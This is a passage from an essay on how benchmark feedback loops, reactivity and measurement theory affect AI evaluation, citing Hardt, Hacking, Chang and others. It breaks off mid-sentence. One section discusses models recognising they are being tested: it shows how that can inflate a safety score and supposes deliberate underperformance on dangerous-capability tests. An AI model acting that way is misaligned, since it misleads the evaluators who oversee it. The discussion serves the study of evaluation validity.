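| 2 | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| 3 | 35 | 48.8 | 72.8 |
| 10 | 39.96 | 89.3 | 519 |
| Eventually | 40 | 100 | grows without limit |

When β is 0.8, the prediction and the average outcome both settle at 100, since 0.5 × 40 + 0.8 × 100 = 100. The prediction is accurate about how long people will watch, but it is 2.5 times the stable signal. When β is 0.5, the prediction settles at the signal's value, 40, only because α and β happen to add up to 1. Someone who saw only the final predictions and outcomes could not tell these cases apart.

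Feedback with β of 1 or more needs an additional control. Developers often add a penalty for large predictions to the loss, a technique called regularisation. Usually they do this to stop a model from fitting accidental features of its training data, but Hardt shows that it can also keep a feedback loop under control. With a penalty of strength δ, the fixed point becomes

$$f = \frac{\alpha f^*}{1+\delta-\beta}$$

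and retraining converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In the example with β = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 makes the prediction settle at 66.7, while a penalty of 2.4 makes it settle at 9.1. The final level therefore partly reflects the developer's choice of penalty.

Retraining can preserve the order of the predictions even though their levels are unreliable. If α and β are the same for every video, retraining multiplies every video's stable signal by the same number, so the best video still comes first. When only the order matters, a developer can also rescale all the predictions to a standard overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the right proportions from almost any starting point, however strong the positive feedback is. For example, if a click depends 90% on a site's ranking and 10% on an item's quality, the site eventually ranks items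 by quality. This may take many rounds, because the main measure of error in his proof falls by only about 10% per round at those strengths.

Unequal feedback can reverse the order. Hardt's more general formula allows each item its own stable part *s*, which replaces α*f*\*, and its own feedback strength:

$$f(x) = \frac{s(x)}{1-\beta(x)}$$

Suppose one video has a stable part of 40 and a feedback strength of 0.5, perhaps because its thumbnail attracts attention whenever the site shows it. A better video has a stable part of 60 and a feedback strength of 0.1. The prediction for the first video settles at 40/(1 − 0.5) = 80, and the prediction for the second settles at 60/(1 − 0.1) = 66.7. Both predictions of watch time are correct, but the worse video ranks higher.

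A penalty above 0.3 would put these two videos back in order, but a developer would need to know the feedback strengths to know how large a penalty to use. Hardt offers a way to find them from three successive predictions. Starting from 0, the first video's next predictions are 40, 60 and 70. The last change is half the one before it, so the feedback strength is 0.5, and the stable part is 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. This works only if the strengths stay constant from round to round. If they vary, the predictions may also never settle.

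Public ratings of language models could behave like the videos if people gave higher ratings to models they knew to be highly ranked. A well-advertised model might gain more from its rank than an obscure one. Chatbot Arena largely avoids this problem by hiding the models' names until people have voted.

Hardt also applies his argument to language models that train partly on text written by earlier models. If a tenth of each round's training text is genuine and the rest comes from the previous model, the new model's distance from the genuine text falls by a tenth each round. If none of it is genuine, the model does not change. These results assume unlimited text and perfect training. Other researchers have found that with limited samples, models can deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own output.

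### A small model of benchmark training

In Hardt's model, the stable signal affects the outcome in every round. Training on a benchmark may lack such a signal, because the developer responds only to the score. The following model is a hypothetical illustration.

Put the score *S* and the capability *C* on the same scale from 0 to 100, so that a model with no test-specific skill would score exactly *C*. Each round of training closes a fraction *r* of the gap between the score and 100, and a share *q* of each gain is real capability:

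$$S_{t+1} = S_t + r(100 - S_t)$$

$$C_{t+1} = C_t + q\,r(100 - S_t)$$

The rest of the gain is test-specific skill. If both quantities start at 40, capability is always 40 + *q*(*S* − 40). With *r* = 0.2, the model develops like this:

| Rounds | Score | Capability if a quarter of each gain is real | Capability if three quarters of each gain is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 52 | 43 | 49 |
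| 3 | 69.3 | 47.3 | 62.0 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 53.4 | 80.2 |
| Eventually | 100 | 55 | 85 |

The score follows the same path in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether capability is approaching 55 or 85. A larger *r* would make the loop settle sooner, but at the same values. Once the score reaches 100, training stops, whatever the capability is. The final capability depends on the starting point and the kind of training along the way, whereas in Hardt's model the starting point eventually makes no difference.

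The score overstates progress by a factor of four when a quarter of each gain is real, and by a third when three quarters is. It can also rank two models in the wrong order before either reaches the maximum score. Suppose one developer closes 30% of the gap each round and a quarter of its gains are real, while another closes 10% and three quarters of its gains are real. After three rounds, the first developer's model scores 79 and the second's scores 56, but their capabilities are 50 and 52.

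In practice, the share of score gains that reflect real capability will vary during training. It rises once a model has used up easy gains, such as learning the answer format, and falls if the model starts exploiting a flaw in the marking. The final capability depends on the average share over the whole rise in score, and evaluators need evidence other than the score to estimate that average. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues obtained such evidence by giving older and newer models the same practice.

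### Why the results for forecasts don't carry over

The 1954 proofs about public forecasts give no reason to expect a benchmark score to be accurate once the loop settles. Later events can show that a forecast was wrong, and a correct public forecast is by definition a fixed point at which the forecast and the outcome agree. A benchmark score describes a model that someone has already tested, and the loop settles without anyone comparing the score with the model's capability.

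People can turn a score into a forecast, for example by claiming that a model that solves 80% of a test's problems will solve 80% of the problems users give it. Publishing the score may then change the outcome. If programmers read it and start giving the model harder work, its success rate may fall below 80% even though the test was sound.

Developers also change their tests, so the loop may never reach its fixed point. In the small model, suppose a developer replaces the test whenever the score reaches 90, and each new test is equally hard but makes the old test-specific skill useless. Even if only a quarter of each gain is real, capability rises to 52.5 on the first test, 61.9 on the second and 68.9 on the third, and continues towards 90. Each replacement lowers the score but keeps the training going. The benefit is smaller if some test-specific skill carries over, as skill with multiple-choice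 questions does.

Changes to a test can also favour a particular developer. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models companies that can invest in real quality, in optimising for the benchmark, or in influencing how much each part of the benchmark counts. For example, a model that scores 80 on coding and 50 on writing has a total of 65 if the two count equally. If its developer persuades the benchmark's designers to make coding count for 70%, the total rises to 71 without any training. This resembles steering in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, since the developer improves the result by changing the test the model faces.

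Several developers also act at once, and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. An appendix to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, models contamination as a game in which each developer chooses how much benchmark data to train on. A developer gains in proportion to how far its contamination exceeds the average, but loses some general ability and risks detection. Depending on the size of that loss and risk, in equilibrium either no developer contaminates or all do so at the same positive level. In the second case, no developer gains an advantage, but all lose general ability and risk detection, and any developer that stopped alone would fall behind.

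*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market with several developers, 13 benchmarks and customers who have different needs. Models have six capabilities, including reasoning, coding, communication and safety. On average, the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than customers do, so a developer that tries to raise its scores improves a different mix of capabilities from the one customers need. Developers in the simulation also publish only their best result so far on each benchmark. Their published scores therefore never fall, and a lucky measurement can make an unchanged model appear to improve.

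Designers can account for these reactions when choosing how to score a test. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) models a designer who commits to a scoring rule, knowing that a developer will then choose the training that benefits it most under that rule. The designer should favour questions on skills that people value and that training can improve at reasonable cost. The questions should also reliably reward real gains in capability, because a cautious developer may not pay for an improvement that might not raise its score.

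## Tests that change what they measure or what its name means

In the small model of benchmark training, a capability of 50 means the same thing in the tenth round as in the first. The meanings of real capability terms may change. Research in the human sciences sometimes changes the people it describes, and the experts then change what their terms mean.

### People who react to being studied

In *Reactivity in the human sciences*, Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024) use "reactivity" for people's reactions to science that can affect the science itself and its claims to knowledge. It can happen while researchers collect data, as when an interviewee says what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear. It can also happen after publication, when people act on a category, prediction or model and so make it more or less accurate. Doing a task because a researcher asked for it isn't reactivity, since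 it gives no reason to doubt the findings.

Some philosophers count only reactions that come from participants knowing about the research. Others count any unintended effect that a study has on its participants.

The best-known reaction to published science is what the philosopher Ian Hacking named the looping effect, in which people change in response to being classified and experts then revise the classification to fit them. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006) gives the example of multiple personality. Around 1970 there were a few sensational cases, and some psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition. More and more unhappy people then showed the symptoms that psychiatrists expected. At first a patient had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists added these larger numbers to the standard symptoms, and therapists tried to draw out more personalities.

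Hacking stresses that a name alone can't do this. Clinics, training weekends and television talk shows also spread the idea and the belief that child abuse caused the condition. Patients who learned of this supposed cause then recovered memories of abuse.

In *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, Tsou (2025) agrees that classifications change people but denies that experts must always revise the classification as a result. A diagnosis of depression will affect how a patient feels and behaves, yet the criteria for depression can stay the same. Experts need to revise them only if many patients change in the same way, and by enough to alter what the term means. Some categories also have a stable biological basis. Down syndrome, for example, involves an extra copy of chromosome 21 no matter how people react to the diagnosis.

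### How a depression score can fall

*Reactivity in measuring depression* (Runhardt, 2021) examines the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often each of nine symptoms has bothered a patient in the past two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. A total of 10 to 14 counts as moderate depression.

If a pregnant woman's depression score falls from 14 to 9 over three months, the first interview may have contributed to the fall. Runhardt cites a South African study in which pregnant women often reported less depression at a second interview, and many of them partly credited the first. She describes three ways this could happen, using terms from Golembiewski and colleagues.

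In alpha change, the woman's level of depression changes. The interview prompts her to seek support, and she becomes less depressed. In beta change, she uses the scale differently. She may have compared herself with people who are worse off, so she now gives a 2 to symptoms she once rated 3. In gamma change, her concept of depression changes, perhaps because she now understands "little interest or pleasure in doing things" differently.

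Runhardt argues that beta and gamma change, which many researchers regard as errors to remove, can be legitimate, meaning that they leave the measurement accurate. If depression were a disease with a single underlying essence, only alpha change would be legitimate. But on the more recent theories she favours, biology limits what can count as depression without fixing one correct definition. Patients then have some authority over how to describe their own mood, though not over how long they take to fall asleep, which a motion-sensing wristwatch can record.

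Even legitimate changes make scores harder to compare. Both of the woman's scores could be accurate when she gave them, and her depression still might not have fallen by five points.

### Changes to the data and to the phenomenon

In *Reflexive Measurement*, Michelson (2023) treats measurement as an intervention, an idea from the philosophy of economics. He calls a measurement reflexive only if it affects the people being studied through their awareness of it. For example, a researcher counting the cars waiting at a traffic light might keep stepping on the light's power cable. This changes the traffic, but the measurement isn't reflexive because the drivers don't know about the study.

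Michelson also distinguishes phenomena, the fairly stable features of the world that researchers want to know about, from data, the evidence for them. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 changed the phenomenon it was studying, because some of the volunteers playing guards and prisoners became so cruel or distressed that the psychologist in charge stopped it early. A survey respondent who hides her opinion of a controversial politician changes only the data.

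His larger example is the 2020 US census. Donald Trump had talked repeatedly about adding a question on citizenship, and by Michelson's calculation the number of Hispanic people who didn't complete the census more than tripled compared with 2010. This didn't change their ages or incomes, but the census had less information about them.

A common remedy for biased data is to subtract a constant error from every answer. Michelson points out that this can't correct for people who are missing from the data, or for answers that have changed by different amounts. Marchionni and colleagues similarly report that if the treatment and control groups in an experiment react to being studied in the same way, the reaction cancels out when researchers compare the groups. Equal preparation also cancels out when researchers rank models.

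Michelson would rather remove the incentive to mislead. Suppose a statistician asks a building's occupants what temperature they prefer. If she averages their answers, someone who likes warmth can raise the result by claiming to want 35 degrees, but if she takes the median, they gain nothing by exaggerating. The equivalent for a benchmark would be a scoring rule under which developers gain nothing from test-specific skill.

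### Whether models react to tests

Michelson accepts the study of primates as a clear case of reflexive research, because monkeys behave differently when they know someone is watching. He leaves open whether AI research can be reflexive, since that depends on what counts as an agent and as awareness.

Most of the feedback from benchmarks passes through developers and does not require the model to be aware of it. If a study covers only the model, the developers' influence resembles outside interference, like a researcher stepping on an instrument's cable. If it covers the whole industry, including the developers, the measurement is reflexive, because developers know what the tests reward and act on it.

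The other view of reactivity counts unintended effects. On benchmarks, test-specific skill is often such an effect, because developers who train on their test results usually intend to improve the capability. BERT's rule about shared words is an example.

Animal breeding may be a better comparison for benchmarks than psychiatry. Hacking once used looping to separate the human sciences from the natural ones. Marchionni and colleagues describe the philosopher Rachel Cooper's objection that breeders' choices change their animals, and the changes affect how people classify them, though the animals know nothing about it. Harriet Fagerberg gives the example of Covid-19, where knowledge of the virus led to restrictions that favoured some variants over others and so changed the virus's genes. Benchmarks likewise affect which models developers keep and build on. Unlike a patient, a tested checkpoint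 stays as it was, and the change appears in its successors.

Feedback can also occur through the model, if it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect a score. Let *a* be the share of test tasks that the model recognises as tests. Then

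$$\text{score} = a\,p_{\text{recognised}} + (1-a)\,p_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

where each *p* is the success rate on tasks of that kind. Suppose the test is about following safety rules, and the model follows them 90% of the time when it recognises a test and 60% of the time otherwise. With *a* at 2%, it scores 60.6%. With *a* at 20.6%, it scores 66.2%. The score has risen by 5.6 points, although the model is no more likely to follow the rules when it thinks a task is real. Recognition could also lower a score, if the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous skills.

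It is uncertain how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Researchers usually detect this recognition from a model's written reasoning, so they can miss cases where the reasoning doesn't mention it. A model may also write that a task looks like a test without then behaving any differently. Evaluators could measure the effect on behaviour by comparing a model's results on matched tasks with and without signs of a test.

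In Michelson's terms, recognising a test changes the data but not the model's usual behaviour. That holds only until the next round of training. If developers then reward the model for good behaviour that it shows mainly when it recognises a test, they may change its weights in a way that strengthens its habit of checking for tests.

### The skill, the evidence and the word

A higher score on a test of "reasoning" can come with three different changes, and they can happen together.

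Feeding evaluation results back into training may change the object being measured, giving the new model more of the skill, as Li and colleagues' targeted training was supposed to do. It may also change the evidence, so that the score no longer tracks the skill as it did before. For example, a model that learns the answer format or recognises the test can score higher without reasoning any better. The concept may also change, if researchers start to use "reasoning" to mean whatever reasoning tests reward.

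Alpha change corresponds to a change in the object, and gamma change to a change in the concept. Beta change only loosely resembles a change in the evidence, because a patient who recalibrates uses the scale differently, whereas a model can gain test-specific skill even though the test is scored the same way.

A change of concept can mislead people even when every score is accurate. Suppose researchers at first use "reasoning" for three skills of equal importance, and there is a sound test of each:

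| Model | Word problems | Finding flaws in arguments | Planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| New model | 80 | 45 | 40 | 55 |
| Rival | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The new model has improved by 15 points under the original meaning of "reasoning" and is behind its rival. Suppose word problems then become the standard test, and people gradually come to use "reasoning" to mean only solving word problems. Under that new meaning, the same model has improved by 40 points and leads its rival by 20. Anyone who hears of a 40-point gain in reasoning but has the original meaning in mind will expect far too much of the model's planning.

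New word problems would expose memorised answers, but they wouldn't help here. The new model would score 80 on those too, because it can solve them.

### From a score to a new definition

*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, May 2026) argues that benchmarks regularly change the concepts they are supposed to test. The argument starts from the claim that every benchmark contains a theory of the capability it tests, because its designers have to decide what counts as evidence. For example, designers who mark only final answers treat how the model reached them as unimportant.

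People then make what Kalaitzidis calls the transferability assumption. They take success on the benchmark as evidence of the broader capability without asking whether that inference is justified. This leads developers who want the capability to optimise for the benchmark's version of it. Researchers then favour the designs and definitions that do well on the benchmark, until the benchmark's version becomes what they mean by the capability. Under this new meaning, success on the benchmark looks like even better evidence of the capability, and the cycle continues.

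Kalaitzidis expects this loop to produce systems that behave like capable ones under test conditions but lack the mechanisms that real capability requires. He also thinks the loop hides this problem, because once a field defines learning as improvement on a fixed set of tasks, researchers will attribute failures on other tasks to too little data or training instead of questioning the definition.

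Kalaitzidis contrasts this feedback loop with contamination and with Goodhart's law, which he says assumes a stable target that the measure fails to track. In his loop, evaluation helps create the target, and he cites Hacking's looping effect as the model. The idea that measurement changes its object is older, since Campbell had already claimed that pressure on an indicator can distort the process it monitors. Kalaitzidis adds that the meaning of the capability term changes too.

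His main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn without people organising their training. The proposed system has one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a third that switches between them. Its designers would compare how many attempts it and people need to learn a new task, and how many hours of exposure it and children need to learn a language.

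Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure how fast a system learns but not how it learns. The proposal draws on cybernetics, which treats learning as correcting errors through real-time feedback from the environment. A system without such feedback might still match the human figures through heavy optimisation on stored data. He argues that the designers' tests still assume the usual theory of learning, which their architecture questions.

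### Whether optimisation redefines a capability

The argument is weakest where it moves from claiming that models are optimised for a benchmark to claiming that researchers redefine the capability as success on it. Tsou's reply to Hacking applies here almost unchanged, since models can change in response to a benchmark while researchers still mean the same thing by the capability's name. OpenAI could reject SWE-bench Verified as a measure of progress in software development only because it hadn't redefined software development as success on the benchmark.

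The audit of the autonomous learning proposal doesn't show that "learning" has changed its meaning. If Kalaitzidis is right, the proposal's tests don't match its claims, which is a failure of construct validity. But that is a mismatch at one moment, and to show a change he would also need to show what researchers meant by "learning" earlier.

Some of what worries him comes from careless naming. Calling a set of word problems a "reasoning benchmark" encourages people to treat the score as a measure of reasoning, whether or not anyone trains on it. They would be much less likely to do so if it were called a word-problem test.

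Better names wouldn't prevent every change of meaning, because old tests can shape new ones. Designers can defend a new benchmark by showing that it ranks models as an established one does, as with ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena. If that were the only check, the new test would probably leave out whatever the old one did. Developers may also stop working on methods that the popular tests don't reward, and after a few years researchers would have few examples of other kinds of reasoning to remind them what was missing. Here the pressure to score well does contribute to the change of meaning, by influencing what people build and what they compare it with.

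Evidence that a concept has changed would have to come from how people use the word. Hacking compares two editions of the same dictionary. The 1992 edition defined autism mainly as abnormal introversion and self-centredness, while the 2000 edition described it as a psychiatric disorder of childhood, marked by difficulties in communication and social interaction. A similar study of "reasoning" could compare what researchers accepted as evidence for and against it before a benchmark became popular with what they accept now. If they once counted it against a model when an irrelevant sentence in the question changed its answer, but now ignore such failures in models with high scores, they have probably changed their standard.

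That still wouldn't show that the benchmark was responsible, because researchers may have learned more about reasoning. Psychologists could be a comparison group. If they still use "reasoning" for all three skills in the table and AI researchers use it only for word problems, the benchmark is a likely cause. If both groups have narrowed the term in the same way, something else is probably the cause.

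A concept can also move away from a test, in the opposite direction from the one Kalaitzidis describes. After a model passes, people may decide that the test never required reasoning. Tsou notes that Hacking's account doesn't predict whether people will conform to a classification or resist it, and it is similarly uncertain whether a concept will move toward a test or away from it.

A change of meaning is not always a mistake. Runhardt compares depression with phenomena such as civil war, whose instances resemble one another without sharing a single defining property. Researchers have to choose how to define such phenomena, and more than one definition can be acceptable. Reasoning seems to be a phenomenon of this kind. But Runhardt's defence of gamma change rests partly on patients' authority over their own moods. A developer has no comparable authority over what "reasoning" means, and it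 has an interest in a definition that suits its model.

### An audit that starts from a theory

Kalaitzidis proposes an audit he calls Epistematics. The auditor states the claimed capability, works out which theory the claim relies on, and derives what that theory requires of a system and its environment. The auditor then checks whether the proposed test can distinguish a system with the required mechanism from one that succeeds in some other way. For autonomous learning, he suggests interrupting the feedback a system gets from its environment. A system that adapts just as well without the feedback wasn't learning from it.

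The audit requires a claim about mechanisms, but many claims about capabilities aren't about mechanisms. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model can solve word problems if it reliably succeeds when it tries, whatever mechanism it uses. A school that wants a model to mark algebra homework may need only that reliability.

Like a benchmark, the audit begins with a theory, and there may be several to choose from. Besides cybernetics, Kalaitzidis draws on traditions in which learning happens through social practice or active exploration of a real environment. He admits that they are partly incompatible. According to some of them, competence cannot be separated from its setting and carried to another. If so, the idea of a machine that learns by itself may not make sense.

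Whether a model learns while playing ARC-AGI-3 depends on the definition of learning. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse at the benchmark's games when the harness discarded its earlier reasoning and its oldest messages. This is a rough version of the interruption test, though it removed the model's memory of the feedback rather than the feedback itself. Sol apparently adapted by using what it had found out, but its weights never changed while it played. If learning means correcting one's actions in response to their results, Sol learned something. Kalaitzidis would presumably say it didn't, because he holds that a fixed-weight system of this general kind can't have the real-time feedback that cybernetics requires. Testing Sol on more games won't resolve this disagreement over the definition.

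The audit therefore still relies on a theory, but it makes the theory explicit so that others can dispute it. Kalaitzidis counts disagreement between auditors as a finding, and he describes the results as candidate criteria that still need empirical testing. He warns that even the open-ended video games he recommends as test environments could become targets like any other benchmark.

He does offer one check that doesn't depend on accepting his theory. He says people should reject his framework if standard benchmarks predict the relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as tests derived from his audit. For example, one evaluator could rank ten models by how many attempts they need to learn a task, and another could rank them by how they respond to interrupted feedback. They could then see which ranking better predicts how quickly the models learn a job that neither test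 included. The evaluators would have to agree in advance on the job and on what counts as doing it well, but neither would have to accept the other's definition of learning.

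## Whether capability facts are independent of the tests

Researchers can agree on every move a model made in a game and still disagree about whether it learned. Such disagreement might suggest that there are no facts about what models can do, only results on whichever tests people choose. Whether this follows depends on how capabilities are related to testing. Testing may help cause capabilities, capabilities may exist only relative to certain conditions, or they may consist entirely of test results.

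### Causal, relational and constitutive dependence

Suppose a benchmark tests the claim that a model can repair software faults. It contains 100 faults and uses hidden tests to check each repair. A developer's first model repairs 30 of the faults. The developer studies the failures, trains on similar faults and produces a second model that repairs 70.

The second model's skill depends *causally* on the testing, because the developer would have trained it differently without the first result. But the skill is still real, just as a room is still warm if a thermometer switched on the heater. If the benchmark disappeared, the second model would keep whatever skill it has.

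A capability depends *relationally* on testing if a model has it only relative to a certain prompt, set of tools or computing budget. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness in this way. Many ordinary facts are also relational without being matters of opinion. Sugar, for example, dissolves in water but not in cooking oil. When people leave out the conditions, two accurate reports can seem to contradict each other.

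The dependence is *constitutive* if the fact is nothing more than the test result. For example, a model is first in a public ranking if and only if the ranking puts it first, so the ranking can't be wrong about that. If the ability to repair software depended on a test in this way, it would make no sense to ask whether training had raised the score without raising the ability. Some objectivity would remain, because anyone could still check the score.

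People have to decide what counts as a repair and how often a model must succeed to be called reliable. These decisions determine what the claim means, but not whether a particular model meets the standard.

So the threat to objectivity comes from constitutive dependence, where the tests help determine what counts as having a capability. The best reason to suspect this dependence is that evaluators can check a test only against another test or judgement, which they would also have to check. Scientists faced the same problem when they tried to measure temperature.

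### How thermometers came to agree

You can't check a thermometer without knowing the real temperature, and for that you need a thermometer you can trust. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. A thermometer shows temperature through something visible, such as the height of a column of liquid. To convert the height into a temperature, you need a law that relates the two, and you can't test that law without already knowing both.

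NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, shows how much the choice of liquid affected thermometer readings. Thermometers containing mercury, alcohol and water agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers had calibrated them at those points. But when the mercury thermometer read 50 °C, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one 26.

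In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which thermometer fluid was right by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 on his 80-degree scale, mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. He concluded that mercury was the best of the three. But his calculation assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. They would have needed a thermometer they all trusted to settle the disagreement.

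Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which Chang calls comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 354.0 and one made with another read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. As Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out, this showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, not that they were correct.

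Regnault's method was also partly circular. His apparatus used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, although he had just shown that mercury was unreliable. The tubes held so little air that an error there hardly affected his results.

Other instruments gave similar readings even though they worked in different ways. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, which uses an electric current, after checking it against an air thermometer. According to NYU, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of his measurement.

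Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration, in which people create "successive stages of knowledge, each building on the preceding one", to serve goals such as precision. They start from something imperfect and use what they learn to correct it. People built the first temperature instruments partly because the liquid seemed to rise when they felt warmer, and then used those instruments to correct their sense of hot and cold. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

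Chang also has a smaller example, which NYU works through. Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of liquids, but the mixing vessel warmed or cooled it. Ideally the vessel would start at the temperature of the mixture, which he didn't know. The remedy is to start the vessel at a guessed temperature, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat. Suppose the liquids alone would come to 60 degrees and the vessel contributes a tenth of the result. If the vessel starts at 50, successive measurements give 59, 59.9 and 59.99.

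This loop settles on the right answer because the experimenter uses liquids at the same starting temperatures every time, and the liquids largely determine the result. The experimenter changes only the apparatus, whereas the developer in an evaluation loop changes the thing being measured. If Regnault could have made water boil whenever his thermometer read 100, he would have learned much less from agreement about the boiling point.

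OpenAI used its o3 model's repeated failures on SWE-bench Verified to find faulty tests, much as Regnault used disagreements between thermometers to find faulty ones. But the same results can be used both to correct the test and to train the model. If the retrained model then scores higher on the revised benchmark, the test may have improved, the model may have improved, or the developer may have fitted the model to the test.

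Chang judges scientific progress by virtues such as consistency, precision and the ability to predict new phenomena. He doesn't think scientists can judge it by how close they have come to the truth, since they have no separate access to the truth.

### Bridgman: the concept is the procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman held a pure form of constitutive dependence. He avoided the circle by denying that anything lay behind the procedure to check it against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his 1927 claim that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

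Bridgman had a practical reason for thinking this way. In his laboratory he produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and all the existing gauges broke down. He had to invent a series of new ones, and nothing guaranteed that "pressure" meant the same thing on each. He thought length had the same problem. People measure the distance to a goalpost with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and Bridgman regarded these as, strictly speaking, two concepts. He thought scientists could use the same name for both, for convenience, if the two procedures gave the same results wherever both applied.

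On this view, "can repair software faults" means getting a certain result on a particular benchmark, with a particular scaffold and budget. The first model scored 30 and the second scored 70, and those scores settle whether the second improved. Its performance on another company's software falls under a different concept.

Bridgman's operationalism has some appeal as a discipline. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, for instance, depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so someone following Bridgman wouldn't refer to "the" time horizon without stating the rule for counting it.

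But if the procedure defines the concept, every procedure is automatically valid, an objection the Encyclopedia credits to Donald Gillies. OpenAI's engineers found tests on SWE-bench Verified that rejected working repairs because a function had the wrong name. A strict operationalist can't call that a mistake, and can only say that the engineers' review is a second procedure that gave a different result. That leaves out why OpenAI trusted the engineers. The hidden tests were meant to show whether the software worked, and in those cases they rejected software that worked.

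Carl Hempel also objected that Bridgman's approach would break science into endless concepts. With language models this would happen quickly, since every new prompt or tool changes the procedure. Bridgman later admitted that his remark about synonymy went "too far when taken out of context" and accepted that some useful concepts connect with measurement only indirectly. His warning about extending a concept to new situations still holds, and it applies when someone uses a benchmark of short repairs as evidence about month-long projects.

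### Borsboom: the attribute causes the score

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, take the opposite position, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, argues that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true. Scientific realism is roughly the view that successful science describes things that exist whether or not anyone studies them.

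Under this definition, validity is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on how much evidence people have. A test could be valid before anyone had shown that it was, and a developer's confidence couldn't make it valid. The definition also applies regardless of how the attribute came about, so a skill that training produced counts as much as any other.

McCullough's *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think* (2017) describes two ways a test can fail. Sometimes we can be fairly sure that the attribute exists, but not that it causes the differences in test scores. In other cases it isn't clear that the attribute exists at all. The ability to repair software seems to belong to the first group, at least on Harding and Sharadin's account, which says a model has the ability if it would reliably succeed when it tries. "General intelligence" is a better candidate for the second.

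The realist asks whether each model's score would have been different if the model had been better or worse at repairs. For the first model, the result probably would have been different on most of the 100 faults. Suppose the second model remembers the solutions to 25 of them. It would still get those 25 right even if it became much worse at repairs. Its other 75 results depend on skill, so skill still causes some of the variation in the score. As stated, the two conditions don't require the attribute to be the only cause, or even the main one. A test can therefore meet them and still overstate the model's ability, here by up to 25 points.

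It is unclear what "the ability to repair software" refers to. One model might repair faults by tracing what the program does at each step, while another adapts repairs it has seen in similar projects. If the phrase only names their reliable success, saying that the ability causes the success explains little. If it refers to a mechanism, the two models have different abilities, and one scale may not be able to measure both.

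I don't think this defeats the realist, and fragility shows why.

A wine glass and a biscuit break easily for different reasons, but both are fragile, and a drop test can show it. The mechanism matters more when someone extends a claim about a capability to new kinds of cases. A model that fixes bugs by tracing the program may cope with an unfamiliar kind of software, while one that adapts old repairs has no relevant repairs to draw on.

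### Isaac: agreement that nobody can decree

Isaac accepts that measurement involves loops and that theory and instruments shape each other, but he holds that scientists can still learn facts that are independent of human interests.

Isaac uses "measurement" to mean placing things in a space where distances are already defined, such as the number line. If a teacher measures students' heights, one student can be twice as tall as another, and that ratio is the same in inches and centimetres. The gaps between the numbers would mean nothing if the teacher instead numbered the students by the first letters of their names. Isaac thinks successful measurement is precise, meaning that repeated measurements give nearly the same result, and convergent, meaning that procedures with different theoretical assumptions arrive at the same value.

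His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin worked it out from the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan got it by measuring the charge on the electron with drops of oil, and he treated the jiggling as a source of error. Other physicists calculated it from the radiation of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky. Early results often agreed only in order of magnitude, but Millikan had four significant figures by 1911, and physicists had at least nine by 2014.

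Isaac notes that all the methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement can't be an independent check on that assumption. But none of them assumed the value they agreed on. Because the distances between numbers were fixed in advance, the physicists couldn't make their results agree by redefining a term, as astronomers could when they decided whether Pluto was a planet.

Scientists choose measurement conditions that produce agreement, but they have to discover which conditions do. For example, water can heat past its usual boiling point without bubbling, and NYU quotes Henry Cavendish's advice to put the thermometer in the steam instead. Cavendish had to find an arrangement that gave steady readings.

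Isaac concludes that successful measurements correctly represent "fixed points", meaning stable features of the world and the distances between them, which stay the same even if the theory about them changes. The fixed point of an evaluation loop is instead a settled score, which may not correspond to anything stable outside the loop.

For software repair, Isaac's approach would call for procedures that can go wrong in different ways. Besides the hidden tests, engineers could review each repair without seeing those tests, and the people who maintain the software could record whether the fault came back within a year. Suppose these gave the following results:

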